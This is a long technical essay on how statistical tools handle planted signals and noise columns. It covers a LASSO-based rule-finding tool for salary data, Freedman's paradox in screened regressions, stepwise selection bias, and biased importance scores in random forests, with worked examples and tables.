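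*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives a loan example in which average causal effects also produce an unwelcome ranking. A bank checks the credit of 90% of men and 20% of women, and rejects everyone it does not check. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit, without a check. She would have had a 4.5% chance of a loan as a man with bad credit and an 18% chance as a woman with good credit, so the average effects rank credit above gender. The paper requires gender to rank above credit because the bank never checked her credit.

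### Why the rule about women comes and goes

Rass and Dallinger report that the direct rule about women appeared under some settings of λ and the iteration limit but not under others. They say that when it was absent, several other rules still implied that women earn less. But "if experience is low then salary is low" implies this only together with "if gender is female then experience is low". A regression that explains salaries cannot produce the second rule, which, as they acknowledge, takes another run with experience as the outcome. A tester who accepts implied findings should list in advance the rules that would count, and require both rules in each pair to be significant.

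The direct rule appeared more often when the LASSO fit stopped early. Rass and Dallinger suspect that longer fits replace a general idea with many specific rules and may overfit. They also point out that the LASSO can have several equally good solutions when columns are exact combinations of one another, as they are here.

There is a simpler possible explanation. Suppose salary depends only on experience, both columns are on a common scale, and being a woman has a correlation of −0.5 with experience. A common way to fit a LASSO is to start with all coefficients at zero and update one at a time. If the program updates gender first and the penalty is negligible, the coefficients develop like this:

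| Round | Gender | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −0.125 | 0.94 |
| 3 | −0.03 | 0.98 |

Gender gets credit at first because experience has not entered the model yet, and loses it as the fit continues. This takes a few rounds with two columns, but can take far longer with hundreds of overlapping rules. In this example, stopping early produces a rule that links gender directly to pay, while fitting longer gives a result closer to how the script works.

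The penalty can also give gender a nonzero coefficient in a finished fit. Suppose salary is the sum of two unrelated columns, each with a correlation of −0.6 with being a woman. The LASSO shrinks both coefficients by λ, and the unexplained part of salary is then related to gender with strength 1.2λ. A column enters the model when this strength exceeds λ, so gender enters no matter how small the penalty is, even though its true coefficient is zero. The de-biasing step should correct such errors, but it works well only when the LASSO fit is already close to the true coefficients, which stopping early does not guarantee.

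### Hits and possible misses in the sample output

Dallinger's documentation includes a sample run on the salary data with λ = 1 and five terms per column. The fitted rules account for 97.8% of the variation in salaries (R² = 0.978), with an average error of 2.7%. These figures are little help in judging individual rules, because many combinations of overlapping rules give almost the same predictions.

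The table shows six of the listed rules. The last two columns are calculated from each rule's support and leverage, assuming 2,987 records, the 3,000 originals minus the 13 that the outlier filter removed.

| Rule | Coefficient | p-value | Records where it is true | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if hiring manager is B and gender is other then salary is high | 0.156 | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| if job position is management then salary is high | 0.128 | 0.54 | 156 | 23 |
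| if university reputation is very high then salary is medium | 0.074 | 0.70 | 269 | 149 |
| if university reputation is very low then salary is very low | −0.077 | 0.95 | 162 | 48 |
| if experience is low then salary is very low | −0.115 | 0.018 | 171 | 66 |
| if experience is very low then salary is very low | −0.198 | 0 | 32 | 7 |

The rule about hiring manager B matches the planted favouritism and is a clear hit. (A p-value of 0 presumably means a number too small for the program to represent.)

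The rule about management jobs is harder to score because the written description of the script leaves unclear whether job position directly affects salary. Rass and Dallinger do not list position among the effects, but it is not a noise column, since management jobs occur with high salaries almost seven times as often as chance would produce. If the script sets higher salaries for managers, the p-value of 0.54 means the test missed a real effect. If the script instead assigns management jobs to people with more experience and raises salaries only for that experience, there is no direct effect to find.

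University reputation is a more plausible example of a column the tool missed, because Rass and Dallinger say that it raises pay. Both listed rules about it have high p-values, even though each is true far more often than chance would predict. However, the sample output omits many rules, and one of those may reflect the effect. A tester would have to test all the rules about university reputation as a group to decide whether the tool missed it.

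The experience rules are hits, but their negative signs are easy to misread. The "then" part of a rule is only a multiplier, so if it is positive, a negative coefficient lowers the predicted salary of people with very little experience, which matches the planted effect. Rass and Dallinger suggest that a negative coefficient may mean the "then" part needs negating, but that would give "if experience is very low then salary is not very low", the opposite of the planted effect. With a positive multiplier, a positive coefficient on "if gender is female then salary is low" raises the predicted salary of women. To measure the pay gap, one has to compare the model's predictions for women and men.

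### The RANDOM column

The RANDOM column in the salary data is presumably a noise column. The sample log shows two rules about it, but the priority filter removed both, so they count as neither passes nor failures of the significance test. The filter also removed a rule about grade average and hiring manager G, so it does not remove only noise.

Some rules about RANDOM may have reached the test, because a noise rule with one condition can have an expected priority above the cut-off. The visible part of the log does not show what happened to those rules.

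The noise rules that pass the filter are likely to have p-values that are too small, because the filter uses the salaries to choose rules. Suppose a noise rule passes only if its leverage is at least one standard deviation above zero, and the regression measures the same relation as leverage. About 16% of noise rules would pass, and about 16% of those would have a p-value below 0.05, three times the stated rate. The filter would still halve the total number of false positives, from 5% to 2.5% of the original noise rules. A count of false positives could therefore make the test look strict even though it is too lenient with the rules that pass the filter.

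### Equal averages with different shapes

In a variant of the dataset, Rass and Dallinger replaced the men's salaries with random draws from a Weibull distribution and everyone else's with draws from a Gamma distribution. They gave the distributions the same mean and variance but different skew, so that comparing average pay would show no gap. They then ran the tool with λ = 1 and at most 1,000 iterations.

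Grade average has no influence on pay in this variant, and the three listed rules about men with very high grades had p-values of 0.46, 0.93 and 0.23. These results are correct, but they count as only one pass because the rules share the same "if" part.

Of the eight listed rules about gender alone, only "if gender is male then salary is medium" was significant at the 0.05 level, with a coefficient of −0.0687 and a p-value of 0.0088. Rass and Dallinger attribute this to the different skew. They take the negative sign to mean that men's salaries deviate from medium, and conclude that the tool has found a difference that an ordinary test would miss.

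The p-value is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.00625 for eight tests. Eight independent tests with no real effect would produce at least one p-value this small about 7% of the time. The paper omits many other rules from the same run, so the proper limit is even lower.

A more basic objection is that a regression on a gender column is itself a comparison of averages. The rule's function has one value for every man and zero for everyone else. Least squares gives such a column a coefficient of

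(average salary of men − average salary of others) / c,

where c is the number for "medium". When the true averages are equal, the true coefficient is zero whatever the shapes of the distributions. Including the other columns doesn't change this, because none of them predicts average pay either. Raskutti and colleagues state the general principle: under squared error, comparing the best predictions with and without a column can only show whether the column changes the average outcome. Gender is irrelevant in that sense here, although it changes the distribution of pay.

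The word "medium" in the rule is therefore not evidence about whether men earn medium salaries. The other three rules about men are multiples of the same column, so they add no evidence.

Rass and Dallinger concede that skewed salaries violate the assumptions about the error term, and suggest a generalized linear model. Such a model normally also describes the average outcome, so it would have the same limitation.

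However, the outlier filter in the sample settings, which keeps only salaries between 25,000 and 85,000, could turn a difference in shape into a difference in averages before the regression runs. Suppose both distributions have a mean of 45,000 and a standard deviation of 15,000. After filtering, the men's average is about 47,600 and everyone else's is about 46,100. With 1,000 men and 2,000 others before filtering, that gap would typically give a p-value of about 0.005. Taking logarithms of the salaries would also separate the averages, but only by about 1%, which is too little to detect in a table this size. The paper does not report whether the variant used the filter. In the sample run on the original data, the filter removed only 13 records, and a filter that removes so few would have much less effect.

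To detect the different shapes reliably, the tester has to change the outcome, for instance to a column that is 1 when a salary counts as medium and 0 otherwise. The tool already computes something similar, because leverage depends on how many men have medium salaries. In the filtered example with five terms, about 34% of men and 29% of the others have medium salaries, so the rule's leverage would be positive. The tool uses leverage only to rank and filter rules.

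## Fifty noise columns in a linear regression

A program that filters rules by leverage uses the outcome twice, once to choose the rules and again to test them. David Freedman's *A Note on Screening Regression Equations* (1983) showed that using the outcome twice can also mislead in ordinary regression. Every column in his table was noise, yet his final model appeared to explain the outcome. Statisticians now call this Freedman's paradox.

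### The two passes

Freedman generated 100 rows and 51 columns of independent random numbers. He used one column as the outcome and regressed it on the other 50. He then kept only the columns with a p-value below 0.25 and ran a second regression on those, using the same 100 rows. Many analysts similarly drop the columns that look useless and report only the second model.

Freedman's simulation had ten repetitions. The blogger Alexej, in *Freedman's paradox*, ran 1,000 and got these averages:

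| | First pass (all 50 columns) | Second pass (columns with p below 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F-statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the whole model | 0.50 | 0.011 |

R² is the share of the outcome's variation that the fitted model accounts for. The F-statistic adjusts it for the number of columns k and the number of rows n:

F = (R² / k) / ((1 − R²) / (n − k))

This version is for a model without an intercept, the kind Alexej fitted. F should be close to 1 if every column is noise. The whole model's p-value is the probability of an F at least as large as the one observed if no column has an effect.

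In the first pass, the F-test correctly finds no significant relationship despite the seemingly high R² of 0.50, because it accounts for the 50 columns. In the second pass, R² is lower, but the regression now appears significant. About 12 columns remain on average, and with 12 columns an F of 3.28 has a p-value below 0.001. The average p-value is higher, at 0.011, because a minority of tables had much larger p-values.

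### Why fifty noise columns explain half the variation

A regression with as many coefficients as rows fits perfectly even if every column is noise, as Babyak points out in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, an introduction to overfitting for medical researchers. With fewer noise columns, the average fit is proportional to the number of columns.

The outcome can be pictured as an arrow in a space with n dimensions, one for each row. The k columns span k of those dimensions, and the regression reproduces the part of the arrow that lies within them. A random arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, so on average each dimension accounts for 1/n of its squared length and the k columns account for k/n. With 50 columns and 100 rows, the average R² is 0.50. If the model has an intercept, the average is k/(n − 1).

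Babyak simulated 15 noise columns, drawing 10,000 samples each of 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows. By the formula, R² should average 0.31, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.08. The simulated values showed the same decline, but even with 200 rows a fair number of models had an R² visibly above zero.

### Why the second pass misleads

If the 50 columns were exactly uncorrelated with one another, the R² of the second pass could be calculated from z, each coefficient divided by its true standard error. For a noise column, z² averages 1, and the column adds about z²/100 to R². A p-value below 0.25 requires a z above 1.15 or below −1.15, and z² averages 2.9 among the columns that meet this condition. On average 12.5 columns pass, a quarter of the total, and they contribute 12.5 × 2.9 / 100 = 0.36, nearly three quarters of the original R².

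If the analyst had picked 12.5 noise columns without looking at the outcome, as the F-test assumes, R² would average 0.125 and F about 1. An R² of 0.36 gives an F of 4.0.

The tests on individual columns are misleading too. The second model leaves 64% of the variation unexplained, and its error variance is estimated as if only 12.5 coefficients had been fitted. The estimate is therefore 0.64/0.875, or 73% of the true value, which makes the standard errors about 15% too small. On average, 2.5 of the 50 noise columns are significant at the 0.05 level in the first pass and about 4.5 in the second, which is over a third of the columns still in the model.

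L. S. Freedman (not David), Pee and Midthune studied this error in a procedure that adds columns one at a time (*The problem of underestimating the residual error variance in forward stepwise regression*, 1992). They found that it becomes a practical concern when a table has more than one candidate column for every four rows, and that it is worse in logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes. David Freedman's table had one column for every two rows.

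The number of candidates matters even when the final model is small. *Sampling Properties of Variable Selection* (Maindonald, 2019) always fits a three-column model to tables with 100 rows of pure noise. With only three columns to choose from, their p-values average 0.5. When the program picks the best three of ten, the median p-value is about 0.1. Babyak calls the discarded candidates "phantom degrees of freedom", because the analyst has used them up although they no longer appear in the model, and says the correct count is closer to the total number of candidates. Counting all 50 in Alexej's second pass reduces the F from 3.28 to roughly 0.45. This removes the false discovery, but it is too strict because it counts the discarded columns without including their share of the fit.

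### Independent columns still correlate by chance

The simulation only roughly matches the estimates Freedman derived for large tables, although Alexej says that it matches them. Exactly uncorrelated columns would give an R² of 0.36 and an F of 4.0 in the second pass, compared with 0.31 and 3.28 in the simulation.

The gap comes from chance correlations between the columns. Even when the 50 columns are drawn independently, any two of them will typically have a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative, in 100 rows. Together, 49 noise columns predict about half the variation in the fiftieth, and the first pass tests each column only on the other half. After the analyst drops most of the columns, the second pass also tests the remaining ones on variation that the first pass did not use to select them, which dilutes the effect of the selection.

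The problem grows with the number of columns. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) simulates 800 independent columns in 60 rows and measures the largest correlation between the first column and any other. In a table of that size, it should typically be about 0.42. An analyst who didn't know how the columns were made could easily mistake that for a real relation. In a test with planted columns, a noise column may therefore score high because it happens to correlate with a signal column.

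### Stepwise selection and confidence intervals

Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, tested stepwise selection, a common automatic procedure that adds and removes columns one at a time, on smaller tables with 40 rows and 20 noise columns. A column entered the model if its p-value was at most 0.15 and left if the p-value rose above that, the default in their software. They ran the procedure on 10,000 tables and computed a 95% confidence interval for every column in each final model. These intervals should contain the true coefficient, here zero, 95% of the time, but on average they did so only 41.9% of the time.

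A 95% interval excludes zero exactly when the p-value is below 0.05, so about 58% of the selected noise columns were significant in the final model. If their p-values had been evenly spread between 0 and 0.15, the figure would have been 33%. The actual figure is higher because the procedure keeps adding the best remaining column and underestimates the error variance as it goes. Lukacs and colleagues note that with an entry level of 0.05, the intervals would never contain the true value, because only significant columns could stay in the model.

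They compared this with model averaging, which combines models instead of choosing one. They fitted all 1,048,576 models that can be made from 20 columns and scored each with AICc, which combines lack of fit with a penalty for the number of coefficients, so lower scores are better. Each model's weight is proportional to exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is its score minus the lowest score. A column's estimate is the weighted average of its coefficients across all the models, with zero for each model that leaves it out.

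Suppose there are only two models. The better one omits a column, and the other scores 2 points worse and gives the column a coefficient of 0.30. The second model has exp(−1) = 0.37 times the weight of the first, so the averaged estimate is 0.30 × 0.37/1.37, or 0.08. The interval also reflects how much the coefficient varies between models. Over 1,000 tables, about 96% of these intervals contained zero.

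The comparison somewhat favours model averaging. Lukacs and colleagues counted stepwise intervals only for the columns that the procedure kept, but counted model-averaged intervals for every column. If stepwise selection kept a fifth of the columns and each dropped column counted as a correct zero, its success rate would be about 88%. Model averaging also pulls estimates towards zero, which is bound to look good when every true coefficient is zero.

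### What selection does to a weak signal

Their other design tests this better because it includes a signal column. The tables again had 40 rows, with seven noise columns and one signal column whose true coefficient was 0.05. The random error had a standard deviation of 1. When stepwise selection kept the signal column, its estimated coefficient averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value. The model-averaged estimate was 0.031.

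The stepwise result follows almost entirely from the cut-off. With 40 rows, the standard error of the coefficient is about 0.16, and a p-value of 0.15 requires an estimate of at least about 0.23 in either direction, so an accurate estimate of 0.05 never passes. If the cut-off is treated as a simple threshold, the estimates that pass average 0.17, and nearly a quarter of them have the wrong sign. The procedure would keep this signal column about 16% of the time, compared with 15% for a noise column.

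A tester who plants a weak signal should therefore check the size and sign of its coefficient, as well as whether the method reports it. Model averaging gave a more accurate estimate here, but it still understated the effect by more than a third. Lukacs and colleagues expect most methods that pick one best model from a small sample to have problems similar to those of stepwise selection, including methods that pick the model with the best AICc.

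Contrary to their argument for averaging coefficients across different models, a column's slope depends on which other columns are in the model. They reason that independent columns are uncorrelated, which is true of the process that generates the table. But in a table of 40 rows, the other 19 noise columns predict about half the variation in any one column.

### Mixing real and noise columns

Flack and Chang (1987) had selection procedures choose from a mix of real and noise columns. According to Hansen's *A Comparison of Variable Selection Criteria for Multiple Linear Regression* (1988), they tested stepwise selection and a method based on R², and both often chose noise columns. The procedures found a fair number of the real columns only under the most favourable conditions. Babyak cites a similar simulation by Derksen and Keselman, in which noise made up 30% to 70% of the columns in the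 final stepwise models. With more candidate columns, the models included more noise columns, and larger samples did little to increase the number of real columns found.

These percentages depend heavily on how many noise columns the tester planted. Suppose a procedure always finds three strong signal columns and keeps 15% of the noise columns. With 20 noise columns, it keeps three, and noise makes up half of the final model. With 200, it keeps 30, and noise makes up 91% of the model, although the procedure is the same. Hansen raises a related objection to judging methods by the number of noise columns they choose. The share of planted noise columns that a method keeps is easier to compare between studies.

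Hansen also criticises the usual assumption that the table contains every relevant column. Real tables are often missing a relevant column, so Hansen's simulations left out a signal column.

### Testing on fresh rows, or allowing for the selection

The simplest remedy is to run the second pass on new rows. The columns passed Freedman's screen because of chance correlations in the first 100 rows, and those don't carry over to new ones. On 100 fresh rows, R² would average about 0.125 again, F would be close to 1 and the p-values would be valid. If there are no new rows, the analyst can split the table, choosing columns on one half and testing them on the other.

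Splitting makes misses more common. In the example from the first section, with 200 rows, ten noise columns and a signal coefficient of 0.5, an ordinary regression detected the signal about 50% of the time. If the analyst screens at 0.25 on 100 rows and tests at 0.05 on the other 100, the signal passes the screen about 59% of the time and then the test about 29% of the time, so the overall detection rate is about 17%. With so few columns it is better not to screen at all, and Freedman's first pass, before any screening, was correct. Screening is hard to avoid when there are more columns than rows.

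A lenient screen loses fewer signal columns at the selection stage. *Cox reduction and confidence sets of models* (2023) examines a screening method that arranges the columns in a square and tests them in small groups. The paper treats losing a signal column as worse than letting in some noise, provided that a later stage can still assess the surviving models. Splitting the sample makes noise columns less likely to survive.

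Another approach keeps all the rows and changes the test. If the columns are exactly uncorrelated and the error variance is known, a noise column that passed the first-pass cutoff of 0.25 has a p-value equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.25. Dividing that p-value by 0.25 makes it valid again, so 0.04 becomes 0.16 and only original values below 0.0125 count as significant at the 0.05 level. The error variance should come from the first pass, because the second pass underestimates it.

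Correlated columns and more complicated selection rules need more elaborate methods. In *Sequential Selection Procedures and False Discovery Rate Control*, G'Sell et al. (2013) aim for a model whose columns come with a statistical guarantee, and accept that it will usually be smaller than the model that predicts best. They leave open whether choosing a noise column is a mistake when it is highly correlated with a signal column.

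Corrected tests also need checking on noise. *Controlling false discoveries in Bayesian gene networks with lasso regression p-values* (2017) compares several programs that compute p-values for the LASSO, using data with no real effects. The paper's own program, lassopv, gave evenly spread p-values, as it should. The p-values from another program, covTest, clustered near 1, which means its test was too strict.

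### Filters in rule-finding programs

Any program that discards rules because they fit the outcome badly, and then computes p-values on the same rows, repeats Freedman's two passes. The priority filter in Rass and Dallinger's tool uses the outcome, so it acts as a first pass whenever the user turns it on. The LASSO in the method they abandoned also acted as a first pass, and Freedman's result would explain why that method sometimes reported very many significant rules. The de-biased LASSO that replaced it does not account for rules that the program discarded beforehand.

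There are also far more candidates than in Freedman's table. The Boston housing data, as counted earlier, yields 2,223 candidate rules for 506 rows, or more than four per row. The warning level of one candidate per four rows comes from stepwise regression and may not apply exactly here, but the tool far exceeds it.

One partial fix is to filter on the "if" part of each rule alone. How often "noise 1 is high and noise 2 is high" is true does not depend on the outcome, so dropping rules whose conditions are rarely met does not distort the p-values of the remaining noise rules. This would remove many of the two-condition noise rules that the priority filter removes, but not a wrongly worded rule such as "if data is medium then outcome is high", because detecting that error requires the outcome. To keep the leverage filter for such cases, the user can apply it and the LASSO selection to one half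 of the rows and compute the p-values on the other half.

A tester can measure the distortion by shuffling the outcome column and then running the whole program, filters included. Shuffling breaks every relation between the outcome and the other columns, so every rule the program finds is a noise rule. Over many shuffles, the excess of p-values near 0 among the surviving rules shows how lenient the filters have made the test.

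## Noise columns in random forests

Freedman screened 50 noise columns once and kept the ones that happened to fit. A decision tree algorithm does something similar at every branch, trying many ways of dividing the rows and keeping the one that best matches the outcome. A random forest consists of hundreds of such trees, so its importance scores can reflect thousands of chance fits. Planted noise columns show how large this effect is, and that it is much larger for some kinds of column than others.

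### Splits, forests and two importance scores

A decision tree splits the rows in two, then splits each part again, and so on. For ten passengers on a ship, five of whom survived, the program that builds the tree looks for a split, such as whether the fare was above 20, that separates the survivors from the others. It measures how mixed a group is by the Gini impurity, which for a yes-or-no outcome is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of survivors. The impurity is 0.5 for an evenly mixed group and 0 for a group with only one outcome. Suppose the fare split puts four survivors and one victim on one side, and one survivor and four victims on the other. Each side has an impurity of 0.32, so the split lowers the impurity by 0.18. The program calculates this reduction for every possible split of every column and chooses the split with the largest.

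In a random forest, each tree gets its own random sample of the rows. This is usually a bootstrap sample, which has as many rows as the table but is drawn with replacement, so some rows appear several times and about 37% are missing. At each split, the program searches only a random subset of the columns. The forest's prediction is the majority vote of the trees, or the average of their predictions if the outcome is a number.

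A column's impurity importance is the sum of the decreases from all splits on that column, each weighted by the share of rows in the group that was split, averaged over the trees. In the example, the first split adds 0.18 to the fare's importance. If a second split on the fare separates one of the groups of five perfectly, it adds half of 0.32, or 0.16, for a total of 0.34.

If the program keeps splitting until every group is pure, the impurity decreases in a tree add up to the starting impurity (0.5 here), whichever columns it splits on. The total divided among the columns is therefore the same for a table of only noise columns as for a table with a strong signal. No column can score below zero, and a noise column scores above zero if even one split on it reduces impurity.

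Permutation importance is the accuracy a model loses when the tester shuffles one column. The formula in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* averages this loss over several shuffles. If a forest is right for 80% of passengers, and for 74% on average when the fares are shuffled, the fare has an importance of 0.06. The tester can measure the loss on separate test rows or, for each tree, on its out-of-bag rows, which are the rows missing from that tree's sample. Unlike an impurity score, permutation importance can be negative.

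### Five columns, 120 rows and 1,000 tables

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) ran the standard test of these scores in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*. They generated 1,000 tables of 120 rows for each setting. Each table had a yes-or-no outcome, one normally distributed continuous column, and four categorical columns with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories.

In the null case, all five columns were noise, so a sound score should treat them alike. Impurity importance and a simple count of how often the trees split on each column both strongly favoured the continuous column and the columns with many categories. Permutation importance was correctly close to zero on average for every column, but it varied much more from table to table for the column with 20 categories than for the one with two. In a single table, a many-category noise column could therefore look very important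 or very harmful.

In the power case, the two-category column was a signal. The chance of a "yes" was 0.5 − r in one category and 0.5 + r in the other, with r set to 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20. Even at r = 0.20, where the chances were 30% and 70%, the signal column's average impurity importance was only slightly higher than in the null case, and the score did not distinguish it from the other columns.

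Permutation importance did better, by an amount that depended on the software. Strobl and colleagues compared randomForest, an R implementation of the original method, with cforest, which chooses its splits differently. The table shows how often the signal column had the highest permutation importance of the five. For comparison, the last row gives an approximate calculated rate for running one ordinary independence test per column and picking the column with the smallest p-value.

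| Method | r = 0.05 | r = 0.10 | r = 0.15 | r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| randomForest, bootstrap samples | 19% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| cforest, bootstrap samples | 32% | 65% | 91% | 99% |
| cforest, samples without replacement | 37% | 73% | 94% | 99% |
| smallest p-value (calculated) | 39% | 75% | 95% | over 99% |

With the weakest signal, randomForest did no better than picking one of the five columns at random, which would succeed 20% of the time. Dividing each score by its standard deviation raised randomForest's success rates to between 23% and 96%. The best version of cforest did almost as well as the simple tests, which suggests that the 120 rows contained little more information. The simple tests would lose their advantage if the outcome depended on a combination of columns, which a forest can detect.

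The noise columns also affected the predictions. At r = 0.20, no method can have an average error rate below 30%. On fresh rows, randomForest was wrong 40% of the time, and cforest with sampling without replacement was wrong 34% of the time.

### Why the number of categories matters

A split on a categorical column sends each category to one of two sides. There are 2^k ways to do this with k categories, but swapping the sides gives the same split and neither side can be empty, so there are 2^(k−1) − 1 possible splits. A continuous column with 120 different values has 119 possible splits, one between each pair of neighbouring values. The more splits the program can try, the better the best one looks by chance, just as the smallest of many p-values looks impressive.

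| Noise column | Possible splits in 120 rows | Share of impurity removed by the best split, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 categories | 1 | 0.8% |
| 4 categories | 7 | about 2% |
| 10 categories | 511 | about 5% |
| 20 categories | 524,287 | about 10% |
| continuous | 119 | about 4% |

The last column is an approximate calculation for the first split of a table where the outcome is a coin flip. The bias is smaller than the number of splits suggests. The column with 20 categories has a thousand times as many splits as the one with ten, but its best split is only about twice as good, because most of the splits are nearly the same as others. The bias can still hide a real effect, since a signal column with r = 0.15 removes about 10% of the impurity on average, no more than the noise column with 20 categories.

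The number of possible splits also depends on the software. If a program codes 20 categories as the numbers 0 to 19 and treats them as ordered, it can split them in only 19 ways. The random forests in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, have worked this way. According to the development notes in scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026), they are gaining an option to split on unordered categories, which will be off by default at first and on by default from version 1.13. The same noise column could therefore score differently after an upgrade.

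Bootstrap sampling adds a separate bias. In any table, a noise column has small chance relations with the outcome, and drawing rows with replacement amplifies them because some rows count two or three times. Strobl and colleagues demonstrated this with chi-squared tests, which check whether two categorical columns are independent. The p-values were evenly spread on the original noise tables but shifted towards zero on bootstrap samples, most strongly for columns with many categories.

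In large tables, bootstrap resampling doubles the average chi-squared statistic of a noise column. A test at the 0.05 level would then flag a two-category noise column about 17% of the time and a 20-category one about 72% of the time. Collecting more rows does not lower these rates, because the bootstrap sample grows with the table.

### Choosing the column before the split

As a remedy, Strobl and colleagues propose using trees that choose columns without bias and drawing each tree's sample without replacement. The scores are reliable only if the user does both. The researchers drew 63.2% of the rows for each tree, about the share of distinct rows in a bootstrap sample.

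The cforest program meets the first condition by testing each column's relation to the outcome and splitting on the column with the smallest p-value. The p-value accounts for the number of categories, so a column with 20 categories gets no advantage from having half a million possible splits. The program looks for the best split only after choosing the column. cforest still favoured noise columns with many categories when it used bootstrap samples.

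The tests take time, and on a plant genetics table with 876 rows and 43 predictors, cforest took 4.8 seconds while randomForest took 0.2. Users can also avoid the problem by checking their columns first, because the original method has no such bias when all columns are continuous or all have the same number of categories.

A newer version of this approach does not remove the bias entirely. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) uses a permutation test to pick the column, but still calculates importance by summing impurity decreases. Having many categories no longer makes a noise column more likely to be picked, but once it is picked, its best split still removes more impurity than a two-category column's would. The paper claims only that the method reduces the bias.

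### Adding noise to the categorical columns

A remedy that takes much less computation is to turn every categorical column into a continuous one. *Just add noise* (Li and Melikechi, 2026) does this by adding a random number between −0.0001 and 0.0001 to each categorical value, which must first be coded as a whole number. A column of zeros and ones then has as many different values as rows, and so as many possible splits as a continuous column, but the original categories are still easy to tell apart. In 51 datasets, the change had almost no effect on prediction error.

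They also prove that the bias affects signal columns. Suppose the outcome is the sum of a continuous column, a two-category column and a random error, each with a variance of 1. The two columns matter equally, but in large tables the continuous column gets two thirds of the impurity importance and the two-category column gets one third. The program can split on the two-category column only once on any path down the tree. All later splits use the continuous column, which therefore also gets credit for fitting the random error. With the added noise, each column gets half.

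They also prove that if every column is noise, the first split will almost certainly use a continuous column once the table is large enough. This is a sound explanation for two-category columns but matters little in practice for columns with many categories, because the continuous column's advantage grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rows. By the same kind of calculation as in the table above, even with a million rows the first split would still usually use a noise column with 20 categories over a continuous one.

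Li and Melikechi tested the remedy on tables with 200 rows, 25 continuous columns and 25 two-category columns. Five columns of each kind were signals, and the rest were noise. They measured how often a randomly chosen signal column outranked a randomly chosen noise column. When the columns were independent and the effects linear, this happened 80% of the time in an ordinary forest, 92% in cforest and 94% in a forest with the added noise. The ordinary forest often ranked all 25 continuous columns, noise included, above every two-category column. The remedy did not improve the rankings of XGBoost, a program that builds each tree to correct the errors of earlier ones.

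The two remedies' results differed more on real data. The forests predicted survival for 306 bladder cancer patients from 425 columns, including cancer stage, which doctors know to be important. Stage had a median rank of 36 in ordinary forests, 40.5 in cforest and 1 with the added noise. Nobody knows the correct rank, but a rank around 40 is hard to believe.

Adding noise makes the columns comparable but does not reduce the importance of noise columns to zero. Li and Melikechi show that if every column is continuous noise drawn in the same way, each gets an equal share of the total importance on average. With ten columns, each averages 10% despite explaining nothing.

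### Two random columns in the Titanic data

The best-known demonstration of these problems is scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*. It predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic from seven real columns, including sex, ticket class, age and fare, and two added noise columns. The noise columns are random_num, which holds a different normally distributed number for each passenger, and random_cat, which holds one of three values.

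The forest had an accuracy of 1.000 on the training rows and 0.814 on the test rows, so it had memorised the training passengers. Impurity importance ranked the numerical columns highest, with random_num among the most important. random_cat scored much lower, but also above zero. Permutation importance, computed on the test rows, ranked sex and ticket class highest and put both noise columns close to zero.

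scikit-learn then calculated permutation importance on the training rows, where both noise columns ranked much higher than on the test rows. This shows that the forest really used them. Any column that gives each passenger a different number can help to separate the last few survivors from the victims around them, but the separation is useless for new passengers. The high impurity score of random_num is thus a false positive about survival but a correct description of this forest.

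When every leaf, the final group at the end of a branch, must contain at least 20 training rows, the forest can no longer memorise single passengers. A split on random_num can normally divide a group of 50 passengers in 49 places. Only 11 of those remain under this rule, and the program cannot split a group of fewer than 40 at all. Training accuracy fell to 0.810, while test accuracy rose slightly to 0.832. The permutation importance of the noise columns fell on both the training and test rows, and the conclusions about the real columns did not change.

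This agrees with *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, which proves that noise columns can be expected to gain more impurity importance in deep trees than in shallow ones. The paper also proposes a corrected score that uses out-of-bag rows. However, larger leaves do not remove the preference for continuous columns. Li and Melikechi prove that in large tables of pure noise, even shallow trees with large leaves give almost all the importance to the continuous columns.

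The example draws its noise columns only once. Li and Melikechi ran a similar test ten times on another version of the Titanic data, adding a shuffled copy of each of the eight columns. They then applied a selection procedure meant to keep the false discovery rate at 10%. Using an ordinary forest's impurity scores, the procedure selected four of the eight shuffled copies on average, including both continuous ones every time. After they added noise to the categorical columns, it selected none of the shuffled copies.

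### Subtracting what a shuffled copy earns

Shuffled copies can also be used to correct the score itself. A copy has the same values as the original column, and so the same number of possible splits, but no relation to the outcome. Its impurity importance is therefore an estimate of the bias. Earlier methods added a full set of copies to the table and grew many forests, which was too slow for large genetic datasets.

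Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, do this within a single forest. Before growing it, their program draws one random reordering of the rows. At each split, it picks candidate columns from a list that contains every column twice, once in the original row order and once in the new order. A split on the original version adds to the column's score, and a split on the reordered version subtracts from it. If a noise column with many categories gains 0.34 from splits on its original version and loses 0.31 from splits on the reordered one, its corrected importance is 0.03.

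They tested the correction on a million tables of pure noise for each of three designs. In one design, ten columns had between 2 and 30 categories. The standard impurity score rose with the number of categories, while the corrected score was symmetric around zero for every column. The corrected score's spread still increased somewhat with the number of categories, so part of the problem that Strobl and colleagues found in permutation importance remains. Another design used genetic markers with the same number of categories but different frequencies. The standard score was higher for markers whose rarer variant was more frequent, and the correction removed that bias too.

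The correction adds little computing time. On an Alzheimer's dataset with 380,157 genetic markers, growing a forest and computing importance took about 7 minutes with the standard impurity score, 9 minutes with the corrected score and 6 hours with permutation importance.

Because the corrected scores of noise columns are symmetric around zero, the negative scores show how large the positive ones can be by chance. The program adds a positive copy of each negative score and uses the combined set as the null distribution. If 400 columns score below zero, the distribution has 800 values, and if eight of them exceed a column's score, that column has a p-value of 0.01. The method needs many noise columns. In a table the size of the Titanic data, perhaps two columns would score below zero, and the smallest p-value above 0 would be 0.25. For such tables, Nembrini and colleagues suggest adding uninformative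 columns or using a different test.

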